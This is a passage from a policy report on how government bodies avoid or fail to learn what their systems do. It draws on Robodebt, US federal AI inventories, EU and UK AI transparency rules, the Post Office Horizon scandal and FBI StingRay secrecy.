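The proposal has the right target, because it penalizes ignorance that would otherwise have few consequences for the institution. But someone must still choose the reference time and the threshold, and these choices largely determine the result. A company could also keep its score low by never building a searchable database.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, is one of the best-documented cases of official ignorance. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

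Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. The system would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, the department would treat her as having hidden A$13,000 and demand money back.

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In 2014 it had obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people involved in the scheme. It found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The proposal that went to a cabinet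 committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. She left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request. The reply to a second request included it, but wrongly claimed that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

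Withholding advice from an investigator is deception, but Wilson's deception began with something closer to ignorance. The commission criticised her for failing to check whether Human Services had kept its promise not to average, and for doing nothing when she had reason to suspect that it hadn't. By 2017 the truth would have exposed those failures, so she had more to lose from it than at the start, as the managers at Karolinska did.

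Other officials kept legal advice unfinished. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called leaving advice in draft an "alarming feature", according to Lawyers Weekly. The law firm Clayton Utz wrote advice that nobody finalised or gave to the head of Social Services, who said she first learned of it in November 2019. Leaving advice in draft helps officials who want to avoid knowing, because they can say that the lawyers had not yet reached a view.

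The Ombudsman's office was partly responsible for what it didn't know. It asked Human Services to comment on its draft report, and one official told colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). The royal commission found that the Ombudsman's own staff were unconvinced by Social Services' legal advice, the Canberra Times reports. The office could have commissioned an outside opinion but didn't.

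The legal tests lead to different conclusions about these events, and wilful blindness is the hardest to establish. The royal commission had suggested that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, might have dishonestly refrained from an obvious inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) rejected this. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, and his department had signed it off without noting any need for new legislation. The NACC was applying anti-corruption law, not the *Global-Tech* test, but Morrison probably wouldn't count as wilfully blind under that test either, since the NACC found no good evidence that he suspected anything.

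Constructive knowledge, meaning what someone should have known, is much easier to show than actual knowledge. In a 2021 judgment that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, Justice Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was an unreliable basis for debts, but that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". If the departments' knowledge is counted together, the government had the essential facts from the beginning. People at Social Services knew of the advice against averaging, and people at Human Services knew that the scheme would use it.

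The decisive check also took little effort. Catherine Halbert, whom the commission cleared, took over responsibility for the scheme at Social Services three weeks before Christmas 2016. She tried to find out why her department had approved it, and by 16 January she had learned of the 2014 advice. The commission thought that with competent independent advice in 2015, the scheme would very likely not have been approved without a change in the law.

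Researchers and investigators still disagree about how much of this was chosen. In *Ignoring harm, saving face*, Hannah and Botterill (2025) find that a wide range of public servants knew of the illegality or had direct evidence of it, while senior executives went to great lengths to avoid acknowledging or recording it. They consider this too repeated and strategic to be a "blindspot" (quoted in RealKM, 2025). The National Anti-Corruption Commission found only two of the six people corrupt. It attributed Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and a failure to involve the department's lawyers properly.

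Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The commission had to decide whether particular people were dishonest on particular occasions, while Hannah and Botterill looked for a pattern across the whole scheme. Bant infers what an organisation knew and intended from the systems it built and kept running, an approach that Australia's High Court endorsed in a 2024 case about a company. Applying this approach to Robodebt as a thought experiment suggests that the government as a whole had a blameworthy state of mind, beyond anyone's individual mistakes. Incompetence explains a fair amount of what happened in 2015, alongside Withnell's deceit, but it is a poor explanation for what followed, when officials had complaints, critical press coverage and their own lawyers' advice.

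### Choice or incapacity?

An oversight body that finds a gap in an agency's knowledge needs to know whether the agency cannot check its systems or prefers not to know. Money and training will help in the first case, but in the second the agency may just spend the money elsewhere. Asking the agency is unlikely to settle the question. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* points out that people who are suppressing information rarely discuss it with researchers. Alvesson and colleagues add that interviewees may exaggerate how hard something was to find out.

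How people handled information that took no effort to get is better evidence. Overwork might lead officials to lose a report or take months to read it, but it gives them no reason to keep finished work in draft or remove an inconvenient document from a reply. Essén and Alvesson cite a study of a municipality that used an algorithm to assign children to schools and avoided and obstructed information about how the algorithm worked. Obstruction takes effort, so it is hard to explain by a shortage of staff alone.

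A lack of capacity should also affect good and bad news about equally. But Karolinska's recruiters had time to seek another reference from an admirer. And if the benefits agency can report every month how much fraud its tool has caught, it probably has the staff to report how many honest people the tool flagged, since both figures come from the same reviews.

An oversight body can also remove the constraint, by lending the agency an analyst for a fortnight or paying for the audit, and see whether the agency accepts. An agency that lacked skill should accept, but one that feared the result would still prefer not to look, because in the example its cost is 6 with a free audit and 2.4 without an audit. Refusal isn't conclusive, since even a free audit takes up staff time and may raise real privacy problems. An offer to share the cost of repairs would test the agency's motives further.

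The hardest cases are those in which someone chose to leave a team short of staff. An evaluation team may be small because nobody thought about it. But if managers asked for an evaluator three years in a row, and a director who had read the complaints refused each time, the vacancy is a way of not finding out. An investigator can look for this pattern in the budget requests.

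## What is lost when each body reports on its own AI?

Governments mostly find out what AI they have by asking each agency to fill in a form. The hypothetical benefits agency returned its form blank because the officer who completed it did not think of a purchased software module as AI. If such mistakes are common, letting each agency report on its own AI is an important reason overseers don't know what is in use. The US federal government is a good place to look for them because an executive order of December 2020 required agencies to keep AI inventories, and the government publishes most of what they report.

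### How American agencies report

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, collects the inventories. Each entry is a "use case", a specific way an agency uses AI in its work, so one product can have several entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list every use they were planning, piloting or running, along with those they had retired since the previous inventory. Agencies had to include AI they had bought and AI embedded in other software, and they were to report any use they were unsure about. The fraud module clearly belongs on the list under these rules.

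The inventory leaves out some AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems. They also leave out research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency's own use or already significantly influences decisions about individuals. For 20 common uses, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings, sorting email and writing code, an agency can report the type of use once instead of listing each instance. The public sees less than OMB does, because agencies may withhold entries that freedom of information law exempts from disclosure. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

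### What the totals measure

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three agencies reported no AI. The other 20 listed a total of about 1,200 uses, but 15 of their inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some left out required details, such as whether a system was still in planning or already in use. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

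That poor record doesn't show how many systems the agencies missed, because GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in. This method catches blank answers, but an agency that described ten systems perfectly and forgot five others would pass. GAO came closer to a direct check with its survey of facial recognition, which mainly concerns law enforcement.

NASA's entries are better evidence of what self-reporting can miss. The agency listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman, quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, said that neither its strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to report research and development uses that it had previously left out. GAO's review had put NASA among the two agencies with the most uses in 2022, so in three years it dropped from near the top of the list to 18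 entries and then returned to near the top. The Department of Energy's total has swung similarly. It rose in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer rules about research, then fell, and then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

NASA is not solely to blame for this. Its spokeswoman said it was responding to changed requirements and to feedback on its 2024 submission, and agencies had long been unsure which research counted. Much of the gap came from an unclear rule that each agency had to interpret for itself. OMB could fix the rule with a better definition and worked examples, and leave the agencies in charge of reporting.

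News reports give different growth rates for the inventory because they start from different 2024 totals. OMB's first release that December listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). After later additions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January 2025. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* measures growth from the December total and gets 105%, while FedScoop measures it from the January total and gets nearly 70%. The lower figure is sounder because it doesn't count late additions to the 2024 inventory as growth. Excluding NASA from both years lowers growth to about 51%.

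The late additions also raised the number of uses that agencies had marked as affecting people's rights or safety, from 227 in the December list to 351 in the later release. Anyone who used only the December list missed more than a third of these uses.

### Agencies that grade their own risk

Once a system is on the list, someone has to decide how dangerous it is. An April 2025 memo from OMB defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give those affected a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

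The memo also lists purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including detecting fraudulent use of government services. But an agency official can set the presumption aside by writing to the agency's own chief AI officer, who has to show OMB the document only if OMB requests it. The agency is also supposed to publish a summary of its reasons. Under this system of self-classification, the overseen agency decides whether the stricter rules apply to it.

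The invented fraud tool shows how much discretion the official has. He could write that a caseworker reviews every claim, so the score is not a principal basis for any decision. A colleague could reply that the score determines whose payments stop. The colleague has the better argument, but the official isn't lying, and no one outside the agency has to compare the two arguments. The Biden administration's earlier test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which would have covered the tool more clearly. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on that administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

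In the 2025 inventory, agencies marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but found not to be. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, according to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Wirtschafter's Brookings report, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had marked as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Eight others gained one. So the new test did not lead to wholesale relabelling, at least among uses that kept their names, but the report could not match uses that agencies had renamed.

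The disagreements between offices are harder to defend. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and has played a part in decisions about early release. One marked it high-impact and the other did not. In the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ruled out the high-impact label whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses high-impact anyway. In both cases, offices in the same department filled in the field and reached opposite answers, which a shortage of staff explains less well than it might explain a blank field. One would expect such disagreements if devolved responsibility matters, because each office's reading of the rule becomes the official record.

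### Labels and the April deadline

When the deadline arrived, agencies could avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by removing the high-impact label, and some agencies did remove it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records management system. The Department of Energy removed it from two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, but moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.

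These are weak examples of evasion, even though the timing looks bad. An office assistant and a filing system may never have deserved the label, and a deadline is a natural time to check. Retiring a tool that can't meet the safeguards complies with the memo. But unless the agency explains a correction, readers of the inventory can't tell whether it was honest or just convenient.

Homeland Security's update, posted in July, three months late, is more troubling. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased the safeguard information it had supplied earlier. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the safeguards, although the department's own entry listed September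 2025 as the date it became operational. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields for the plate reader, though all of them had previously read "in-progress".

The same update shows that self-reporting had missed, or at least misclassified, a system already in use. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The July version gave its start date as June 2025. For a year, anyone relying on the public inventory would have believed that the tool was not in use. ICE corrected the entry itself, and the new version names the supplier, the risks and the safeguards. The department also moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact. Agencies can correct their own mistakes through self-reporting, but here ICE chose when to do so.

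The Netherlands Court of Audit noted in its 2024 survey that organisations have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low risk, because high-risk systems must meet extra conditions. The Dutch organisations put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" category. These classifications may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. To find out how many were wrong, someone without the same incentive would have to classify a sample of the "minimal risk" systems again.

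### Self-classification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar decision to the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. An annex to the Act lists sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A system with a listed purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile individuals can't be exempted this way, so the fraud tool probably wouldn't qualify.

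A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission tried to abolish this registration duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, but failed. Providers must still register the systems they have exempted, though they now have to supply less information, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

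The duty to register exemptions was worth keeping. Suppose a regulator believes that about 500 recruitment tools are on sale, and finds 100 in the database as high-risk and 300 as exempt. It can ask for the written reasoning behind 30 of the exemptions and check how much of it is sound. It also knows that roughly 100 tools are missing. Without the duty, it would see only the 100 high-risk tools, and could not tell a provider that had considered the law and reached a doubtful conclusion from one that had never heard of it.

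The database will still leave gaps. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems but not of exempt ones, so a provider's mistaken exemption also hides which agencies use its product. Entries for police and migration systems go into a non-public part of the database. There is also little experience to judge by so far. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the amendments, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The Commission has drafted guidelines on classification, which should reduce honest disagreement but will do less about providers' incentive to claim an exemption.

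### Who keeps the list?

Dutch organisations named 433 systems to the Court of Audit, nearly 20 times the number in the public register. The comparison is a little unfair, because 167 of the systems were still experiments and the organisations had stopped using another 141. But even if all of the 22 or so registered systems were among the remaining 125, fewer than one in five of those would have been in the register. The organisations named these systems when an auditor asked, so ignorance inside the agencies can't explain why so few of them were in the public register.

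In Britain, an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. In *Government Departments*, a written answer of 24 February, the minister Ian Murray (2026) gave no number, explaining that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Britain does have the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Government policy, though not law, makes the standard compulsory for departments and for associated public bodies that serve or deal directly with the public. The government enforces it through spending approval. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record.

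Tying publication to money is clever, because a team that ignores a request for transparency will still want its budget. It seems to have helped. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says the government launched the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2025. It reports 125 published records and says that by the end of 2025 departments had cleared their backlog of tools identified as of March that year. But the backlog covered only tools that departments had identified, and left out their associated bodies. The condition also applies only when somebody asks for money for an algorithmic tool. The invented agency's module arrived as an upgrade within a contract for case-management software, so it might never have triggered the condition.

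Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a general statement about their AI instead of a list of systems. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, checked whether agencies had done so. Their study is the closest thing to an outside count in any of these countries. In August 2025 they could find no public list of the agencies bound by the policy and no central collection of statements. So they took a list of 221 federal entities from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 to websites, and searched those sites by computer and by hand.

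The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, later gave Weatherall and her colleagues its own list of 92 entities that it considered bound by the policy and compliant with it. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014. They could find neither a website nor a statement for it, so nobody can have checked that entry. They also identified 30 entities, including the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Reserve Bank, that might be bound by the policy but for which they could find no statement. Some of the 30 may have good legal grounds for being outside the policy, but a body that monitors compliance ought to be able to settle such questions.

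Many of the 110 statements that Weatherall and colleagues did find contained little information. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the official standard, saying roughly that nobody outside the agency deals directly with its AI, or is seriously affected by it, unless a person is involved. A reader can't tell from this whether the public never deals with the agency's AI or does so with an official involved. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the standard, which combines several different questions. In another five cases, they could not work out whether the agency was using AI at all.

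### New York's missing list

In 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, could not answer residents' questions about decisions that the city's algorithms had produced. He introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code. A later draft would have required only a public list of all the automated decision systems in use and the purpose of each. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history of what followed, recounts that the council removed every disclosure requirement during negotiations that December. That left only a task force to recommend how the city should govern these systems.

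The task force began work in mid-2018 and spent much of its first year discussing what an automated decision system was. Members from outside government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. In April 2019 the chairs told a council hearing that the city did not plan to produce a list, for the public or for the task force. They wanted instead to develop criteria for what counted as a system. They admitted that after nearly a year the members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any of the city's systems.

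The city made the task harder by trying to agree on a definition before listing its systems. People agree on a definition much more easily when they have 50 real cases to argue over, and a rough list could have marked doubtful entries as doubtful. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, a research group that had a member on the task force, published its own chart of systems in the city, compiled from news reports and public documents. The city could have made a better one by asking its agencies.

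Richardson worked at AI Now and edited the history with contributions from groups that had campaigned for disclosure, so it is hardly neutral. The official report by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) thanks 12 city agencies and offices, including the police, for "insights or informational briefings", which suggests that members eventually learned something about the city's systems. The law that created the task force, which the report quotes, did not require the city to disclose anything that would interfere with police operations or reveal suppliers' proprietary information. But the city's own officials made the admissions at the hearing, and the law's exceptions could hardly have covered every system in every agency.

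In New York, devolved responsibility only partly explains why the task force could not name the systems it was charged with advising on. The mayor's office could have asked for a list and decided not to. A week after the task force reported in November 2019, a council member introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year.

### Do inventories get better?

A flawed inventory that people can criticise is better than none, and defenders of inventories can point to steady improvement. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, and the number of agencies taking part rose from 21 to 41, by Brookings' count. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* describes the early inventories as full of inconsistencies and sometimes errors, and the 2024 version as generally better. That year OMB first put the data on a public code-sharing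 site, where anyone could compare agencies. Wirtschafter could notice the two labels for PATTERN only because both offices had published theirs. Before 2020 no outsider could have noticed such a discrepancy.

But some changes have made the inventories less informative. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) told agencies to keep retired uses on the list, marked as retired. Under the 2025 rules, an agency can drop a retired use after one more year. ICE has just retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond since 2019, so it could soon disappear from the current inventory. Friedler found that Veterans Affairs gave less detail about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. Several agencies don't give each use a permanent number, so a renamed tool looks like an old one ending and a new one starting. More than 85% of the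 deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though some agencies filled in more of it around the April deadline.

A rising total of reported systems could mean better reporting or simply more AI. To tell which, an overseer needs a second, independent count. Suppose an agency's inventory lists 40 systems. An auditor who hasn't seen it goes through invoices, talks to staff, and finds 20 systems, 12 of which are on the list. The inventory includes 60% of what the auditor found. If it includes the same share of all the agency's systems, the agency has about 67 and has missed about 27. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The agency's true total is probably higher, since a module buried in a contract is hard for both the agency and the auditor to find. But even a rough estimate, repeated every few years,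 would show whether inventories were becoming more complete.

The argument for bulk reporting is stronger. OMB is right that reporting every instance of AI in commercial software is impracticable. A senior OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If every office listed its own chatbot, a reader looking for PATTERN would have to search through thousands of entries about email. Some agencies have already listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once.

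The bulk categories describe what the software does but not what depends on it. Summarising a lengthy report is one of the 20 categories. When a press officer does it, little can go wrong. If a benefits official uses the same software on a claimant's medical file, the summary could leave out the sentence that would have won the claim. OMB's rules require a separate entry for that use only if the agency has already decided that the summary is a principal basis for the benefits decision.

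## What do contractors and suppliers keep out of view?

Even a careful agency can report in its inventory only what it knows, and much of what it knows about a purchased system comes from the supplier. If this reliance on suppliers is an important reason agencies know too little, better contracts should help them learn more.

### How a purchase stops information

Confidentiality is the most familiar obstacle. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so suppliers often forbid customers to share technical details. Bunnell (2021) argues that even algorithms with fundamental flaws may escape scrutiny because US courts protect trade secrets strongly and state records laws are weak. Agencies often buy automated systems in secret or with little public oversight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. In New York, the police released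 part of their correspondence with three companies about predictive policing only after the Brennan Center for Justice sued. Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Right Way to Regulate Algorithms* reports that even city council members struggled to understand how their precincts decided where to send staff.

A confidentiality clause matters only if the agency has something to disclose, and the agency may never have bought the right to test the product or see the supplier's own results. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, write that in standard government purchasing, officials assess cost, the supplier's stability and performance of the contract, but not where a model's training data came from or whether anyone can explain its results. They drew this from existing literature and have not tested it in real agencies,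 but it is plausible. An agency that forgets to ask about these things before signing has little leverage afterwards.

Subcontracting makes the problem worse. In the invented example, the company that sells the benefits agency its fraud tool might rent a language model from a cloud company, which gets it from an AI developer. The agency has a contract only with the seller. If four in five contracts required the supplier to report faults, a warning from the developer would reach the agency in only about half of such three-contract chains (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

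A list of formal subcontractors would not include a supplier whose AI model a contractor uses under a general licence. In a dispute over whether defence contractors could use Anthropic's Claude models, government lawyers told a court that banning Anthropic as a supplier would not stop a contractor from using Claude under such a licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

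A supplier can also add AI to software that an agency already has. If the feature arrives in a routine update, the purchasing office has no new contract to review. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which inadvertently tested how well they knew where they were using it. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This suggests that the department had no complete record of its dependencies, although even a good inventory might not have shown how much work relied on each tool.

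Officials sometimes use AI tools that their agency never bought. An official can paste a claimant's letter into a consumer chatbot, on terms that the official accepted with a click. Salahuddin and colleagues call such use "shadow AI". They cite a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security company, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. These figures are not estimates for civil servants, and UpGuard sells protection against such risks. Salahuddin and colleagues also point out that an agency's computing, security, legal and purchasing teams each have a defined job, none of which covers a caseworker's private choice of chatbot. Better contracts can't fix this, but an anonymous staff survey or a check of network traffic would reveal more.

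### Forty-two requests

The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much the public could find out about purchased algorithms in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 open records requests in 23 US states about six predictive programs, including tools for policing, child protection and pretrial release decisions. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. University researchers had made that tool for the county. This is consistent with the idea that off-the-shelf products are harder to examine, but one case isn't enough to prove it.

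Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies and suppliers claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but that missing records were a bigger obstacle. Often the supplier had never given the agency information about the design, or nobody had written down what the tool was for and how well it worked, so relaxing trade secrecy would not have produced those documents.

Governments have since changed some of the rules. In Britain, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Public Sector* (2025) that suppliers must now give departments enough information to complete their published records of algorithmic tools. The rules allow exemptions for commercially sensitive material, and Murray did not explain who decides whether a supplier's claim is justified. In the United States, OMB told agencies in an April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, to seek contract terms for continued testing and monitoring and for notice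 before a supplier adds new AI features. In August 2025 the Defense Department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

These rules address the weakness that Brauneis and Goodman identified, since they require or encourage agencies to obtain information from suppliers. Repeating the 42 requests would be a good way to find out whether auditors and the public now learn more.

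### Fujitsu and the Post Office

Horizon, the computer system at the centre of Britain's Post Office scandal, was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu developed and ran it for the Post Office, a government-owned company. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, who were responsible for missing money. If Horizon recorded £10,000 more than a branch had in its till, the Post Office could demand the difference from the subpostmaster, and it often prosecuted. Between 2000 and 2014 it used Horizon data to convict 736 people, according to ITPro's *Post Office workers convicted of theft due to faulty software*.

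The case against a subpostmaster was much weaker if somebody else could change the branch's accounts. Fujitsu's engineers could do so from their own offices, and at least some Post Office staff knew it. In 2010 staff from both companies met to discuss a software fault that had put branch accounts out of balance. One option was for Fujitsu to write a value into a branch's account, which, according to the meeting notes, could raise questions of "tampering". In 2014 the accountancy firm Deloitte told the Post Office that Fujitsu staff with the right privileges could alter branch records.

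The following year the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, told MPs that remote access was not possible. Computer Weekly recounts that the company added in writing that Horizon had "no functionality" for the Post Office or Fujitsu to edit or remove a transaction once a branch's accounts had recorded it. Ron Warmington was an investigator at Second Sight, an independent firm the Post Office had hired. He said his firm began recording its conversations with the Post Office because the company was "starting to feign a misunderstanding of our clear-cut questions", and that it had never recorded a client before.

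It is less clear what ministers knew. They had doubts about Horizon before it reached most branches. A parliamentary committee reported in 1999 that ministers had lost faith in the programme, partly because of doubts about the technology's resilience, according to the Post Office Scandal Project's *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021). But in 2010 the minister responsible, Ed Davey, at first declined to meet the campaigning subpostmaster Alan Bates, saying that the government kept the company at arm's length. A government representative sat on the Post Office's board from 2012. This shows that ministers relied for information on the company whose conduct was in question, as the ministry relies on the benefits agency, but not that they knew about remote access.

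The criminal courts were in a worse position, because the Post Office was usually both the alleged victim and the prosecutor. A Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence in some of these cases. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that this engineer had known of faults in Horizon and had not told the courts. For seven years the Post Office withheld this advice from the people convicted in its prosecutions.

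When subpostmasters sued as a group, the Post Office told the High Court that both versions of Horizon "were and are robust" and counterclaimed damages for fraud, according to the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). The Post Office admitted that remote access was possible, but only when it had no choice. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without a subpostmaster's knowledge and that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people.

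The reliance on an outside contractor explains part of this. Subpostmasters could not inspect Fujitsu's systems, and the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to explain them. The law firm Travers Smith's *The Post Office litigation* also points to poor controls on remote access and a failure to keep proper logs. Without good logs, even an honest Post Office could not have established who had changed which account. But the Post Office had learned the central fact by 2014 at the latest, and it went on denying it to Parliament.

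An MP with a technical adviser might have challenged that denial. Most IT experts would expect a network of that size to allow remote access, according to Kroll's *Findings of the Expert Team in Bates & Others v Post Office*, so the useful questions were who had access and what controls applied to them. The Post Office also had reason to stay on good terms with its supplier, Fujitsu, which it could not easily replace. Six years after the litigation, it was still running branches on Horizon and paying Fujitsu millions of pounds, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

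### The FBI's agreements with police

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal where they are. The best-known model is the StingRay, which the Harris Corporation sold to American police forces. Harris needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment. The approval was conditional on state and local police completing a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI before acquiring the device, according to text from one such agreement in MuckRock's *FBI StingRay nondisclosure agreements*.

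Dozens of agencies signed the agreement. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last*, which draws on an unredacted copy, reports that it gave the FBI the right to seek the dismissal of a criminal case if evidence about the device might compromise the technology. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an FBI agent told an Arizona court that disclosing the device's existence and capabilities would reveal sensitive police technology. The FBI maintained that police could admit using the device and that it would ask them to drop a case only as a last resort.

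Some police officers understood the agreement differently. The Century Foundation's *What's Behind the FBI's Obsessive Stingray Secrecy* reports that a Baltimore detective, asked whether it instructed him to withhold evidence even under a court order, said yes. Techdirt's *Baltimore Prosecutors Withdraw Evidence Rather Than Talk About Police Department's Stingray Usage* describes another case, in which a detective cited the agreement when lawyers pressed him on how police tracked phones, and prosecutors withdrew key evidence of a robbery. According to Privacy SOS, a Florida man accused of armed robbery faced years in prison until his lawyer demanded evidence about the device and prosecutors offered him six months' probation. The connection is less clear in St. Louis, where prosecutors also dropped charges shortly before defence lawyers could ask about the device. Privacy SOS's *St. Louis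 appears to have dropped prosecutions to protect stingray surveillance* acknowledges that they insisted the two were unrelated.

A judge can't decide whether a search was lawful without knowing that it took place. In March 2016 a Maryland appeals court held that a nondisclosure agreement covering police use of cell-site simulators obstructs a court's ability to decide this. The next month a Baltimore judge threw out important evidence in a murder case because police had used a simulator without a search warrant. As many as 2,000 convictions in the city could then be challenged, according to The Intercept's *FBI Chooses Secrecy Over Locking Up Criminals* (2016).

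The FBI's reason for secrecy looks weak in hindsight. The documents the ACLU obtained contained no details that would help anyone avoid detection, and the Century Foundation notes that the best countermeasure, switching off the phone, was already well known. The secrecy also damaged the prosecutions that the devices were meant to help.

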